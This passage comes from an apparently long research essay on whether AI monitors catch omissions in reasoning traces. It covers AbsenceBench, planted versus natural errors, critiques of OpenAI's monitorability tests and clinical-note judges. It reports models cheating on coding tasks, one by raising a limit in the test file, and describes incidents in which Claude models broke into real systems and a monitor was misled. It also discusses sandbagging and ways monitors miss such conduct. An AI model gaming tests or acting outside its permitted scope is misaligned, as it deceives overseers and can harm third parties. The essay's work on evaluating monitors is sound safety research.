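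For a closer comparison, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter at the same rate as they had deleted lines. On poems, three models scored about 99.5 at finding the insertions, but 73.5, 32.8 and 30.2 at finding the deletions. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because a model can recognize a line about Hogwarts by its style in a nineteenth-century poem, and even more easily in a block of code. A fairer test would insert a line that the same poet could have written.

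The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. That would be a problem for monitoring, where a trace may omit only one consideration. But the scoring may explain part of the effect, since F1 falls as true cases become rarer.

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a transformer (the design behind most language models) draws on earlier text. Each position in the input has a vector, called a key, and the model gives more weight to positions whose keys match its current query, another vector. A deleted line has no position, so it has no key. To test this explanation, the team marked each deletion with the words "missing line". Scores rose by an average of 42% relative to the unmarked versions.

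| Model | Poems, gaps unmarked | Poems, gaps marked | Pull requests, gaps unmarked | Pull requests, gaps marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.5 | 87.4 | 35.7 | 64.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.2 | 50.4 | 31.3 | 46.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.8 | 60.7 | 29.0 | 46.8 |

The gains fit the attention hypothesis but do not establish it, because the markers also make the task easier by showing how many gaps there are and where. This is the kind of outside information that the theorem about reviewers rules out. Fox and colleagues note that markers could not help a monitor in practice, since whoever inserted one would already have to know where the gap was. They propose listing the facts that should appear and checking for each one.

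Evidence on newer models is thin. In June 2026 the leaderboard on the project's website, AbsenceBench's *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still showed only the original 14. The one later result comes from *Croissant Tasks* (2026), a paper on machine-readable descriptions of benchmarks, which reran AbsenceBench on Claude 4 Sonnet. The model scored 98.6 on poems and 100 on number sequences. On pull requests it scored 44.7 with the original prompts and 23.4 with more generic ones. (The first full run had gone much worse because the model stopped following instructions on long inputs. These scores come from a second run in smaller batches, with automatic checks on the output.)

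The low scores on pull requests came from models listing lines that had not been deleted. With the original prompts, Claude 4 Sonnet found 99.9% of the deleted lines, but it listed about 13 lines per document when fewer than four were missing, so only 29% of its answers were right. Reporting only recall would have suggested that the problem was solved.

Claude 4 Sonnet is well behind the best models of late 2026, so the 2025 scores don't show a current limit. Finding deleted lines in poems and number sequences is probably close to solved. Success on those tasks would not show that a monitor can notice omissions, because a monitor has no complete version of the trace to compare with the one it is reading. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues tested only deleted text, not missing evidence or reasoning steps, and they say that a model could do well on their benchmark and still handle omissions badly.

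### Cases that intervention tests leave out

Intervention tests have a different problem with omissions because of how they adjust recall. They divide recall by R, the share of target answers that the monitor has to flag. R is (p₁ − p₀) / p₁, where p₁ and p₀ are the rates at which the model gives the target answer with and without the planted fact. If the model ignores the fact, p₁ equals p₀, so R is 0 and the adjusted recall is undefined. If the fact makes the target answer less common, R is negative and the adjusted recall is meaningless. The metric can therefore score only cases in which adding the fact increased the measured rate of the target answer. This conclusion is inferred from the formula, not from experiments.

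Testers might take 100 health cases and restore to each a missing laboratory result that points to the right diagnosis. In 60 of them, the model might then give that diagnosis more often, while in the other 40 it would ignore the result and its answers would stay the same. The monitor's score would come entirely from the 60. If a later model ignored the result in 70 cases, the score could stay the same or rise, as long as the traces in the remaining 30 were clear. A developer who tracked only this score would not see that the model was overlooking more evidence.

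Skipped considerations also occur within the cases the test keeps, where the metric counts them as clean. In the invented prescription test, if the target answer is to avoid the dangerous drug, the interaction has a clear positive effect overall. The 40 dangerous prescriptions are then runs in which the model was given the interaction but did not give the target answer. If the monitor reports that the interaction influenced the answer in any of these runs, the metric counts a false alarm. It therefore rewards a monitor for flagging none of the 40, including the 15 in which the trace never mentions the interaction.

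The metric works as intended, since a model that skips a fact has not changed its behaviour. Outcome-property tests don't require a change in behaviour, so Flaky Tools can score a model that carries on without a tool it needed. But a missing tool is a gap in what the model received, whereas a skipped consideration is something the model received, or could have worked out, and didn't use.

### A test that keeps them

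To test a monitor on skipped considerations, testers would add a fact that ought to reverse the model's answer and keep the cases in which the answer stays the same. They would start with a file that has one clear answer, such as the record of a patient for whom drug A is the obvious choice. They would then add a medicine that makes drug A dangerous, and prepare a control file with a harmless medicine in its place. The two files should be equally long and detailed, so that the monitor can tell them apart only by the medical facts.

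The model answers both versions many times, and the testers sort the results before any monitor sees them.

| Planted medicine | Prescription | Trace | What the monitor should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous with drug A | Drug A | Never mentions the interaction | Flag it and name the interaction |
| Dangerous with drug A | Drug A | Mentions the interaction | Flag it, in a separate count |
| Dangerous with drug A | A safe drug | Either | Leave it alone |
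| Harmless | Drug A | No interaction to mention | Leave it alone |

Because the test includes harmless files, a monitor can't score well by flagging every short or incomplete trace. It must also name the interaction that the trace left out, so it gets no credit for flagging a case because of the dose while missing the omission.

Deciding whether a fact ought to reverse the answer requires a standard that does not depend on the model or the monitor, which is hard to get in some fields. When Fox and colleagues had two leading models grade how much individual details from medical consultations mattered, the models barely agreed, with a kappa of 0.18 (0 means agreement at the level of chance and 1 means perfect agreement). Written criteria raised kappa to 0.66, though with a different pair of models and a different set of details. Testers should therefore write the criteria first and keep only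 facts that every expert grades as decisive.

They also need many more files than silent cases. If 15 files in 100 produce a silent failure, as in the invented example, collecting 200 silent cases takes about 1,300 files with the interaction. With 200 cases, a monitor whose true recall is 20% would usually score between about 14% and 26%, which is enough to distinguish it from a monitor with 40% recall.

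To compare monitors, testers should give all of them the same set of traces. Comparing models is harder because each model fails in different places. A strong model may skip only the most obscure interactions. A monitor would then look worse on that model even if the model's traces were no less informative.

### The reply that this is only incompetence

A defender of the current tests can answer that a doctor's AI assistant that overlooks a drug interaction is just bad at prescribing. An ordinary accuracy test reveals the wrong answer, and the trace adds nothing. On this view, the intervention metric should exclude the case, because a monitor is meant to catch a model that hides what it is doing, and a developer looking for deception does not want thousands of flags for honest mistakes.

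Much of this is correct for a benchmark with an answer key. Accuracy on the planted files shows how often the model misses the interaction, and testers should report it beside the monitor's score. But there is no answer key in actual use. Someone reading the prescription can spot the mistake only if they already know about the interaction or think to look for it, and people run monitors partly because nobody has time to check every file that way. A test of skipped considerations measures whether the monitor can do this checking for them.

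The reply also assumes that testers can tell incompetence from sandbagging, but both can produce reasoning that never mentions the drug interaction. Testers can separate some of these cases by asking the model directly, in a fresh conversation, whether the two drugs are safe together. If it can't answer correctly, the failure belongs in the accuracy results. If it can, the model had the information and didn't use it, although the question itself may have prompted it to consider the interaction. Neither result shows whether the omission was intentional.

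A harder version of the objection is that the test may measure how much the monitor knows about pharmacology, not how well it reads traces, because it has to find the interaction itself to catch the 15 silent prescriptions. Testers can check this by running the monitor again with the file and the prescription but no trace. If it catches just as many, the trace contributed nothing, and the developer should present the monitor as a second opinion on the answer. If it catches more with the trace, it may have used the trace to see which facts the model had considered and concentrated on the rest. It could also catch fewer with the trace, because the monitor, too, might accept a fluent case for the wrong drug.

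## The view that planted cases cannot stand for natural ones

The proposed drug-interaction test would measure how often a monitor catches planted omissions. A developer needs to know how often it catches the omissions that models make in ordinary use, which nobody has counted. Sceptics doubt that the first rate predicts the second. If they are right, even a well-designed test of planted omissions would not show how far to trust the monitor.

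### Error seeding

Software engineers faced the same problem in 1970, when Gerald Weinberg suggested hiding known errors in a program to see how many a programmer would find. He took the idea from air-defence radar, where the system put artificial aircraft on screens to keep operators alert and measure their performance. He conceded that artificial bugs could not be as realistic as artificial aircraft.

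Harlan Mills proposed using planted errors to estimate how many natural ones a program contains. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a report for the US Air Force, compares the method to a wildlife census, in which biologists tag some animals, release them and count how many of the tagged ones turn up in the next catch.

Suppose testers plant 20 faults, and reviewers find 15 of them along with 30 natural ones. The reviewers' recall on planted faults is 75%. If their recall on natural faults is the same, then:

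natural faults = natural faults found / recall on planted faults = 30 / 0.75 = 40

That leaves 10 natural faults undiscovered. But if natural faults are half as likely to be found, recall on them is only 37.5%, so there are 80 in total and the reviewers have missed 50. The reviewers would report the same counts in both cases, so no one could detect the mistake from the counts.

The calculation fails because it assumes that reviewers are equally likely to find every fault. According to the Air Force report, this is doubtful because some errors are quick for anyone to find, while others are hard to find. Reviewers then find mostly the easy faults, and the calculation estimates only how many of those there are, so its estimate is too low. If testers instead plant a kind of fault that reviewers rarely look for, recall on planted faults will be too low and the estimate too high.

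A developer does the same calculation when using a monitor's recall on planted omissions to estimate how many natural ones it misses. If the monitor catches 75% of planted omissions and 30 natural ones in a month, the developer would conclude that it missed 10 natural ones, when it could have missed 50.

### The same reviewers on planted and natural bugs

The size of the difference depends on the task. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) measured it for code in Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Twelve language models reviewed 42 designs, each in three versions: one correct, one with a natural bug that another language model had made while writing the code, and one with a planted bug, such as a swapped operator. Across all the models, the reviewers missed the natural bug in 28 of 504 reviews and the planted bug in 9 of 504. False alarm rates were nearly the same, at 22% and 21%.

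Recall was therefore 94.4% on natural bugs and 98.2% on planted ones. Misses matter most for a monitor that is supposed to prevent rare and serious failures, and the planted figure would understate them. A developer who applied it to the 476 natural bugs that the reviewers caught would estimate that the reviewers had missed about 9 others, a third of the true number.

Mahmud suggests that a planted bug is easier to catch because it changes one visible symbol, while a natural bug is in code that a model wrote to look right. Omissions could differ in a similar way. Deleting a step can leave a gap in the argument, but a model that never thought of a drug interaction may write a coherent argument for the wrong drug. We can't estimate the size of this effect from the Verilog result, because the reviewers were looking for errors in code, not gaps in reasoning.

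### Problems in OpenAI's released tests

A critique published in August 2026 examined the monitorability tests that OpenAI had released, beginning with the hint tests. For these, OpenAI's method first removes every question on which the hint does not reliably change the model's answers. The filter is necessary because a weak hint makes the test trivial. If a model gives the hinted answer 30% of the time without the hint and 31% with it, the hint accounts for only one in 31 of the hinted answers, and a monitor gets perfect adjusted recall by flagging that fraction of them.

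The critics ran the method on three small DeepSeek models and found that few questions survived.

| Question set | Total questions | Average share surviving, by model | Questions surviving in all 100 resamplings, by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 90 | 19% to 24% | 7 to 15 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 445 | 16% to 17% | 24 to 31 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 500 | 3% to 5% | 2 to 6 |

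Different questions remain for different models, so two models' scores on the same benchmark can be based on different questions. A developer could compare the models only on the questions that remain for both, but on AIME that might leave only a handful. A stronger hint would keep more questions, though a hint that sways one model may not sway another.

OpenAI's method discards a dataset if the filter keeps fewer than 10% of its questions, so it would have rejected the MATH results. The AIME and GPQA results meet that threshold, but their samples are still small. Researchers continue to use the tests to compare models. In October, *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) scored 12 models on six of the tests and correlated the scores with how well each model followed instructions about what to write in its trace. When the filter keeps different questions for each model, some of the differences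 in score may come from the questions.

The critics also examined Impossible Coding Tasks, which a model is supposed to be able to pass only by cheating. OpenAI's method sets a limit on the length of a solution by dividing the length of a reference solution by a random factor. For one reference solution of 1,317 characters, the method set a limit of 96, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a correct solution in 93. The reference had been written to be readable, which the task didn't require.

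The critics recreated the tasks and ran each one five times. The model passed every software test in 24 of 250 runs with the limit on length, and in 24 of 125 with a limit on running time. The benchmark counts all of these passing runs as cheating. One of the critics sorted them by hand and found that some contained honest solutions. In one variant, with a stricter time limit and an explicit instruction not to cheat, all 14 did. The benchmark would therefore record a miss for a monitor that correctly ignored an honest solution.

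Other cases were harder to classify. When given a limit of 20 characters, the model decided that it must be a typing error, raised it to 2,000 in the test file and wrote a solution that worked. The critics leaned towards calling this cheating but found some of the model's justifications fairly convincing. When they counted only the clearest cases as cheating, the monitor's score on the tasks with a length limit rose by about 17 percentage points. The score therefore depended substantially on how the testers defined a case, since the traces and the monitor's verdicts stayed the same.

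The critics argue that even with these faults repaired, only outcome-property tests bear on misbehaviour. Intervention tests measure how well a model discloses what influenced it, and process tests measure how fully it writes out its steps. Neither shows that a monitor would catch a model doing harm. This is a fair objection to using a high average over the suite as evidence of safety. It is weaker if the developer wants to know about omissions in general, because an undisclosed influence on a diagnosis matters even without harmful intent. Outcome-property tests also give no score when the model never misbehaves, as happened in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*.

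### When the audit itself is wrong

A test can also fail in ways that leave no trace in its results, and so can an audit that checks the test. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, studied audits that edit benchmark questions and check whether scores change only when they should. They audited five safety benchmarks with two small open models and recorded the faults in their own code:

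- An edit never reached the model. The code changed the labels on the answer options, but the scoring program built its prompts from a different file, so on two benchmarks every "edited" prompt was identical to the original.
- The program that extracted answers from the model's text could read only 44% of them in one case and counted the rest as wrong.
- The scoring reversed a benchmark's meaning. A score of 0.99 looked like excellent fairness, but it meant that the model nearly always preferred the stereotyped sentence.
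- The calculation of uncertainty resampled original and edited questions separately, although they came in pairs.
- One measure had two opposite readings. When a model's answers did not change with the demographic details in a question, either the benchmark was broken or the model was fair.

The team introduced another scoring error while fixing the first. It made the measured effect of some edits exactly zero, and they found it only by inspecting the model's raw probabilities.

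The same kind of accident can happen in an omission test. If a coding error left the dangerous medicine out of the patient file, there would be no interaction for the model to mention or the monitor to notice, but the testers would record a silent failure that the monitor missed. Testers can catch this by checking the exact text the model and the monitor received.

None of the ten combinations of model and benchmark could have passed all six checks that Li and colleagues propose, because two of the checks were not fully in place. Their study shows that such faults happen but doesn't measure how common they are. A later audit of tests for models that read images, *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), also reports such a fault. Its own code had copied correct answers into the models' responses, which reduced the number of unanimous conflicts it found from 134 to 12.

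The same caution applies to the August critique, which used one model to attempt the coding tasks and one person to sort the results. The critics warn that another model could produce quite different rates.

### Failures that nobody thought to plant

The last problem is that testers can plant only omissions they have thought of, which careful engineering cannot fix. The theorem in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* applies to testers as well as reviewers, since nobody can certify that a list of possible omissions is complete. The testers' choices probably also favour the monitor. An interaction that a tester thinks of easily is likely to be well documented, and so likely to appear in the medical literature the monitor was trained on. Monitors may most often miss the omissions that testers do not think of.

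Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises provides an example. The prompts said that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic's pre-release tests gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. They had never included a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its permitted scope.

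Anthropic then ran newer monitors on the records. Those that read traces after the fact caught the other incidents but missed the one Anthropic considered most worrying, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The monitor concluded from the model's reasoning that everything was simulated and nobody was being harmed. Because the trace contained plenty of reasoning, the case provides little evidence about whether monitors notice missing reasoning. But a developer who had tested the monitor only on scenarios imagined in advance could easily have overlooked that it could be misled in this way.

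### Why natural cases cannot simply replace planted ones

Defenders of planted cases can accept all of this and reply that natural cases come without labels. Measuring recall requires knowing which cases are real, including those the monitor missed. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that nobody can validate a detector without examples they can label confidently, and that apparent deception in real use is often at least as hard to label as deception in a constructed test. They have similar doubts about models trained to deceive, since the training may teach only a reflex.

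Labels cannot be taken from the trace here because, as Smith and colleagues point out, this would count all unstated deception as honest behaviour. A developer who searched traces for admissions would collect many cases of deception, but only those the model stated.

Omissions are easier to label than deception in one respect, because the label doesn't have to depend on intent. Smith and colleagues discuss a model whose training rewarded it for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically in its summaries. It is unclear whether it planned this or had acquired a habit, but either way nationality affected the summaries without appearing in them. Similarly, a pharmacologist could identify a skipped interaction without knowing why the model skipped it, although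 someone would still have to read the files.

Natural failures that people later repaired do come with labels, because the repair identifies the fault. For *DataTrace*, Kwok, Lin and Luo (2026) collected faults in data systems from public code repositories and kept those where the old version reproduced the problem and the repaired version did not. But this method finds only faults that somebody noticed, so the sample is again biased towards easy cases.

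User complaints have the same limitation. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to find failures from the way users respond. This can reveal problems that no tester imagined, but a patient's carer who has never heard of the interaction will not complain that the model left it out.

The wildlife method needs no planted cases. Two reviewers work independently, and the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of the total. In the Air Force report's example, a program has 100 errors. One reviewer finds 20, the other finds 25, and 6 are on both lists, so the estimate is 20 × 25 / 6, or about 83. A developer could do this with two monitors, once an expert had confirmed their flags. But two language models are likely to notice the same obvious omissions and miss the same obscure ones, which would make the overlap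 too large and the estimate too low.

Anthropic did something close to this when it searched about 481 million transcripts for further incidents. The search found all four that the company already knew about and no others as serious. That is encouraging, but with only four known cases, the search's true recall could be as low as 40%. Planted cases are the only direct way to get hundreds of cases with known answers.

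### Making planted cases more informative

Testers can reduce the gap between planted and natural cases by rating how realistic the planted ones are. *BuggyMLE* (2026) rates bugs planted in machine learning code from 1 to 5. Bugs rated 1 are open sabotage with an invented comment to justify it. Those rated 4 or 5 resemble honest mistakes, such as returning the order in which items would be sorted when the task called for their ranks.

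If planted cases are graded by difficulty, a developer can reweight the results to match the mix of easy and hard cases in real use. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of easy omissions and 30% of hard ones. On a planted set with equal numbers of each, its recall is 60%. If 80% of natural omissions are hard, its recall in use will be 42%.

The adjustment requires knowing the natural mix. The Air Force report illustrates the problem of not knowing it with a program that has 1,200 easy errors, 600 medium ones and 200 hard ones. The reviewer finds none of the hard errors, so calculating each grade of difficulty separately gives good estimates for the easy and medium errors but none for the hard ones. A developer who doesn't know the mix can still report recall for each grade, which shows how badly the monitor might do if most natural omissions are hard.

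A planted bug that looks natural may still be easier to find than a natural one, so a realistic appearance is not enough. *SWE-Synth* (2025) asked 11 people with Python experience to tell synthetic bugs from real ones, and they were right only 55% of the time. But they saw each bug next to its repair, so the result doesn't show how hard the bugs were to find. Mahmud's design is the better check because the same reviewers face both planted and natural cases.

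A monitor may also react to suspicious material without working out whether it indicates harm, and decoys test for this. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) tested monitors on 2,520 planted harmful cases and 2,520 decoys made of disconnected facts. In a test about drug interactions, a decoy might be a medicine that has an alarming reputation but is safe to take with the proposed drug. Kwok and colleagues also planted misleading clues and recorded whether an agent had inspected the evidence for its diagnosis. On average, 18% of correct diagnoses came from agents that had inspected less than half of the evidence.

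Samples from real use can then test whether the planted result is roughly right. If one output in 1,000 contains a serious omission, experts who read 10,000 randomly chosen outputs should find about ten. If the monitor had flagged six of them, its true recall could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. That range is too wide to choose between two monitors, but it would show that a score of 95% on planted cases was too high. The experts have to read the outputs without seeing the monitor's flags, because otherwise they may look hardest at the outputs it flagged.

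## Whether monitors miss omissions more often than visible errors

Planted cases are a poor guide to how many natural omissions a monitor misses, but they are better suited to comparing omissions with visible errors. When testers plant both in the same texts and use the same monitor, many of the features that make planted cases unrealistic affect both kinds. The comparison can still mislead if testers pair subtle omissions with glaring errors. Three teams have planted both kinds, in moral arguments, clinical notes and lists of correct answers. Models usually caught fewer of the omissions, though the size of the gap depended heavily on how the testers posed the question.

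Every text leaves something out, so false alarm rates matter even more than usual here.

### Moral arguments

The arguments that Park and colleagues edited are the closest of the three to a reasoning trace. Each comes with an image, a short scenario and a verdict on whether the conduct is acceptable. To create an omission, the team had a model score how much the verdict depended on each sentence, then deleted an important sentence and edited the text around the gap so that it read smoothly. For a contradiction, they rewrote a sentence so that it negated its own main claim. For a hallucination, they added a plausible detail that neither the image nor the scenario supported.

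Each of 800 participants read one argument and said whether it contained a factual or logical error. The team also gave the task to models and compared three prompts. The first used the same general question the participants got, the second defined the three kinds of error, and the third added an instruction to check for a missing premise.

| Reader | Omissions flagged | Contradictions flagged | Hallucinations flagged | Clean arguments flagged (false alarms) |
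|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, general question | 39% | 69% | 66% | 16% |
| Model, general question | 31% | 75% | 82% | 20% |
| Model, with definitions | 79% | 98% | 99% | 20% |
| Model, told to check for a missing premise | 90% | 82% | 80% | 50% |

People flagged arguments with an omission 24 percentage points more often than clean ones. For contradictions and hallucinations, the difference was more than 50 points.

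A reader can answer yes to the general question without having found the planted flaw. People flagged 27% of clean arguments when the verdict disagreed with the official label for the scenario, compared with 4% when it agreed. Some of them apparently treated a conclusion they disliked as a mistake in the reasoning. They also flagged more omissions when the verdict disagreed with the label, 48% compared with 31%, but this rise was smaller than the rise in false alarms. People flagged 50% of hedged arguments and 41% of confident-sounding ones, and the difference was largest for omissions.

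Omissions were the hardest kind of error to detect for all six models that Park and colleagues compared, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the model rows in the table show that recall depends heavily on the prompt. Including definitions raised omission recall by 48 points without adding false alarms. Also telling the model to check for a missing premise raised recall by another 11 points, but it raised false alarms by 30 points. The g-mean² score for omission detection was 0.25 with the general question, 0.63 with definitions and 0.45 with the extra instruction.

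The 79% is probably an overestimate. The definitions told the model what kinds of error the testers had planted, and Park and colleagues point out that developers most need to catch the kinds they have not anticipated. The team also used a model with the same list of error types to check each planted error, and made a new edit whenever one failed. This favours omissions that a model with those definitions can recognise.

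Asking the same model again catches only some of the omissions it missed. In a separate test, a model judged 50 arguments of each kind five times. It caught contradictions in every call, hallucinations in 95.6% of calls and omissions in 28.4%. The five calls caught 42% of the omissions at least once, compared with the roughly 81% expected if every call had an independent 28.4% chance of success. The model mostly missed the same omissions each time, so a developer could not fix the problem by taking a vote across repeated calls.

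Park and colleagues also had a model look for errors in unedited arguments by other models, and omissions were the most common kind it reported. It flagged errors in 23% of one set of arguments by GPT-5.2, but the same prompt had flagged 20% of clean arguments, so false alarms could account for much of that figure. Two annotators reviewed a sample, with 92% agreement, so it is unlikely that all the errors were spurious. The exact share of unedited arguments with an omission remains uncertain.

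### How the clinical notes were built

Fox and colleagues at Composo, a company that builds tools for evaluating AI, studied AI scribes. These scribes draft a clinical note from a recorded consultation, and a second model, called a judge, can check the note against the transcript and flag problems. The judge is a monitor with an unusually good source, because the transcript contains everything that was said.

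The team had a model list the facts in each transcript that a complete note should contain, without showing it any note. Other model calls then checked the list for unsupported, trivial or missing items. On consultations the team had written, this process recovered 646 of the 650 facts the human authors had listed. The team then corrected an existing note until it contained the important facts, and used the result as the clean version.

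To make most of the omissions, the researchers found every passage in the note that stated a chosen fact, then deleted either all of them or only the main one. Models from two different families checked the results. The finished set has 500 pairs, each with a clean note and a copy containing one error. The copy omits a fact in 298 pairs and adds or alters one in the other 202.

Each omission has one grade for how much of the fact remains elsewhere in the note (nothing, a fragment or a full restatement) and another for how much the fact matters. A critical omission could change the patient's care or create a safety risk, a supporting one makes the record worse, and a peripheral one has no plausible clinical consequence. Two models graded each fact, and the team took the lower grade when the models disagreed.

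Of the 126 attempts to delete a fact completely, 55 (44%) failed, mostly because the fact survived elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. In 18 of the failures, the deletion also removed other information, and in 15, some of the deleted text had not stated the fact. Some failures occurred because the target combined several facts, such as a patient's whole medical and surgical history. Clinicians also tend to state a finding once in the history and again in the reasoning behind the diagnosis, so deleting one mention can leave the other.

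The successful deletions therefore over-represent facts that a note states only once. The checkers also rejected notes that looked as if text had been removed, so a judge could find these omissions only by noticing that a fact was missing, rather than by spotting a gap in the writing.

### What the judges caught

The main measure is paired discrimination, the share of pairs in which a judge scores the flawed note below its clean version, with ties counting as half. A judge that guesses gets 0.50. Fox and colleagues tested all eight combinations of three design choices: whether the judge checked only that the transcript supported the note or also that the note left out nothing important, whether it gave a yes-or-no answer or a score, and whether it answered once or eight times.

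The eight designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered facts, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the four designs that were not instructed to look for missing facts. However, the other four still scored only 0.54 to 0.63 on omissions.

A deployed judge is never given the clean version, so its flags on single notes are more informative. The table shows two of the designs, each with a GPT-family judge and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

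| Judge and task | Omissions flagged | Added or altered facts flagged | Clean notes flagged (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, support only, yes or no | 9.6% | 84.0% | 8.9% |
| GPT, support and completeness, score | 4.7% | 58.7% | 5.7% |
| Gemini, support only, yes or no | 13.0% | 92.6% | 2.7% |
| Gemini, support and completeness, score | 19.9% | 90.9% | 2.1% |

The GPT judges flagged notes with an omission about as often as clean notes. Gemini did better, especially when it had to check for completeness, but it still caught visible errors more than four times as often as omissions.

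Instructions that raised recall mostly raised false alarms too. When the GPT judge answered yes or no and also checked for completeness, it flagged 40.3% of notes with omissions but also 31.8% of clean ones. On moral arguments, by contrast, definitions greatly improved recall without adding false alarms. Selecting recognisable omissions may explain part of the difference. The clinical task is also larger, because the judge has to compare dozens of facts in a long transcript with the note, while the moral arguments are short.

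Some of the gap could come from how Fox and colleagues built the pairs, because all the added and altered facts came from an earlier round of construction, while most of the omissions were new. When they kept only the new omissions, the gap in paired discrimination for the best design grew slightly, from 0.31 to 0.33. Some notes still stated the omitted fact elsewhere, so they may not have been deficient, but the best design scored only 0.69 even on omissions where nothing survived.

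Unlike most current monitors, the GPT judges also had to answer without reasoning first. On a smaller set of pairs, a large reasoning budget raised one judge's score on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67. Its score on added and altered facts rose too, so a gap between the two scores remained.

### Listing the facts and then checking them

Fox and colleagues got better results by changing the task. Their system never asks a judge whether anything is missing. It works in five steps:

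1. A model reads the transcript without the note and lists the clinically important facts, about 39 per note.
2. Another call removes unsupported and duplicate facts and grades the rest by how much they matter.
3. The judge goes through the list and decides whether each fact is fully present in the note, partly present or absent.
4. The system looks again at each fact that the judge called absent.
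5. It flags the note if any critical fact is still absent.

Suppose a patient mentions an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin and the note leaves it out. A judge reading the whole note would have to think of the allergy unprompted. In the five-step system, the allergy is already on the list, so the judge only has to check whether it is in the note.

The system caught 72 of 293 omissions (24.6%) and flagged 3 of 112 clean notes (2.7%). Recall was still low, partly because the rule checks only for critical facts, and about half of the omissions involved facts graded below critical. Recall on critical omissions was 39.7%. Extending the rule to supporting facts raised overall recall to 59.0%, but it also raised the false alarm rate to 35.7%, because good notes often leave such facts out.

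Detection also depends on how the system combines the judge's answers. One missing fact among 38 hardly changes average coverage, so a system that flags notes with a low average will overlook most omissions. On one set of notes, with false alarms held at 2.1%, a threshold on the average caught 7.6% of omissions and the rule about critical facts caught 20.6%. Both used the same answers from the judge.

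An automatic prompt optimiser produced a single prompt that used much the same method, telling the judge to list the facts and check each one. When the judge had room to reason, this prompt caught 36.9% of omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of clean notes. Without that room, the judge couldn't carry out the procedure, and the prompt caught 23.0% of omissions and wrongly flagged 21.9% of clean notes. The single prompt cost about a tenth as much per note as the five-step system, but it returned only a score, while the five-step system identified the missing fact.

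The list accounts for only part of the improvement. When the team gave a judge the list but still asked for one overall score, paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. It rose to 0.79 when the judge answered separately about each fact on a list of similar length. A developer who adds a checklist to a monitor's prompt but asks for an overall verdict should therefore expect only about a quarter of the gain.

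Neither method did well on facts that were still restated elsewhere in the note. The five-step system caught none of the 57, and the single prompt caught 4. The five-step system was also poor at noticing added or altered facts, with a paired discrimination of 0.66. An invented examination finding doesn't remove any listed fact, so a developer would need a second monitor for visible errors.

Composo designed the five-step system and has a commercial interest in these results, although it has released the pairs, prompts and judgments. A physician on the team reviewed ten notes on which the system and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which judgment came from which, and agreed with the system every time. The physician agreed less often with the system's grades. Of ten facts the system had treated as critical, the physician graded only one as critical when blinded and six after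 reviewing the context, though all ten were clinically material.

### What happened on real notes

The team then ran the methods on 261 notes from three commercial scribes. An earlier review had confirmed an omission in 87 of them and found no problem in the other 174. With their original settings, the five-step system flagged 51.7% of the notes with a confirmed omission and the single prompt flagged 85.1%. Both rates were about twice as high as on the planted cases, but the false alarm rate also rose, to 22.4% for the five-step system and 44.2% for the single prompt.

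Real notes have more gaps than a clean note with one fact removed. The five-step system found an average of 2.0 missing facts per real note and 1.1 per note with a planted omission, so a flag on a real note may refer to a different omission from the one the reviewers confirmed. An automatic comparison of the wording found that the flag named the same fact in 34 of the 45 flagged notes with a confirmed omission. By that stricter standard, the system caught 34 of 87, or 39%.

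The false alarm rates are also uncertain, because some of the supposed false alarms were probably real omissions. A note counts as clean only if the earlier review found nothing wrong with it, and the share of notes with a reportable problem ranged from 27.8% to 96.5% depending on how strict the reviewers' standard was.

After the team chose a new threshold on the real notes, the single prompt caught 32.2% of the confirmed omissions with a 5.2% false alarm rate, while the best ordinary judge caught 29.9% with a 9.8% false alarm rate. The single prompt still produced about half as many false alarms, but it caught only slightly more omissions. On the planted notes, it had caught more than four times as many omissions as the same judge, with a similar false alarm rate. This is an example of the sceptics' worry, because a developer who compared the two methods only on planted notes would have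 expected a much larger benefit.

### Lists of correct answers

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* makes omissions easier to respond to by letting the reviewer write down the missing item. Testers showed a model a proposed list of correct answers, such as the words that can express a given meaning. They used three versions of the list, one correct, one with two wrong entries added and one with two right entries removed. The model then named entries to remove or add.

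On the lists of synonyms, Qwen2.5-14B named 86% of the planted wrong entries but only 15% of the missing words. The larger Qwen2.5-72B named 38% of the missing words, but it also suggested many more additions when nothing was missing, averaging 5.5 words per correct list compared with 1.2 for the smaller model.

The paper also tested GPT-5.1 and compared how often the model named each planted error with how often it proposed the same type of edit to a correct list. One set of lists used synonyms, and the other used a mechanical rule, such as "contains a double letter", and let the model see all 15 candidate words.

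| Lists | Planted error | Planted error named | Same type of edit on correct lists | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical rule | Wrong entry | 94% | 64% | +30 |
| Mechanical rule | Missing word | 64% | 54% | +9 |
| Synonyms | Wrong entry | 86% | 65% | +20 |
| Synonyms | Missing word | 57% | 84% | −27 |

For missing words under the mechanical rule, the 95% interval on the difference runs from −1 to +20 points, so GPT-5.1 may have flagged those omissions no more often than it raised false alarms. For wrong entries, the interval is well above zero.

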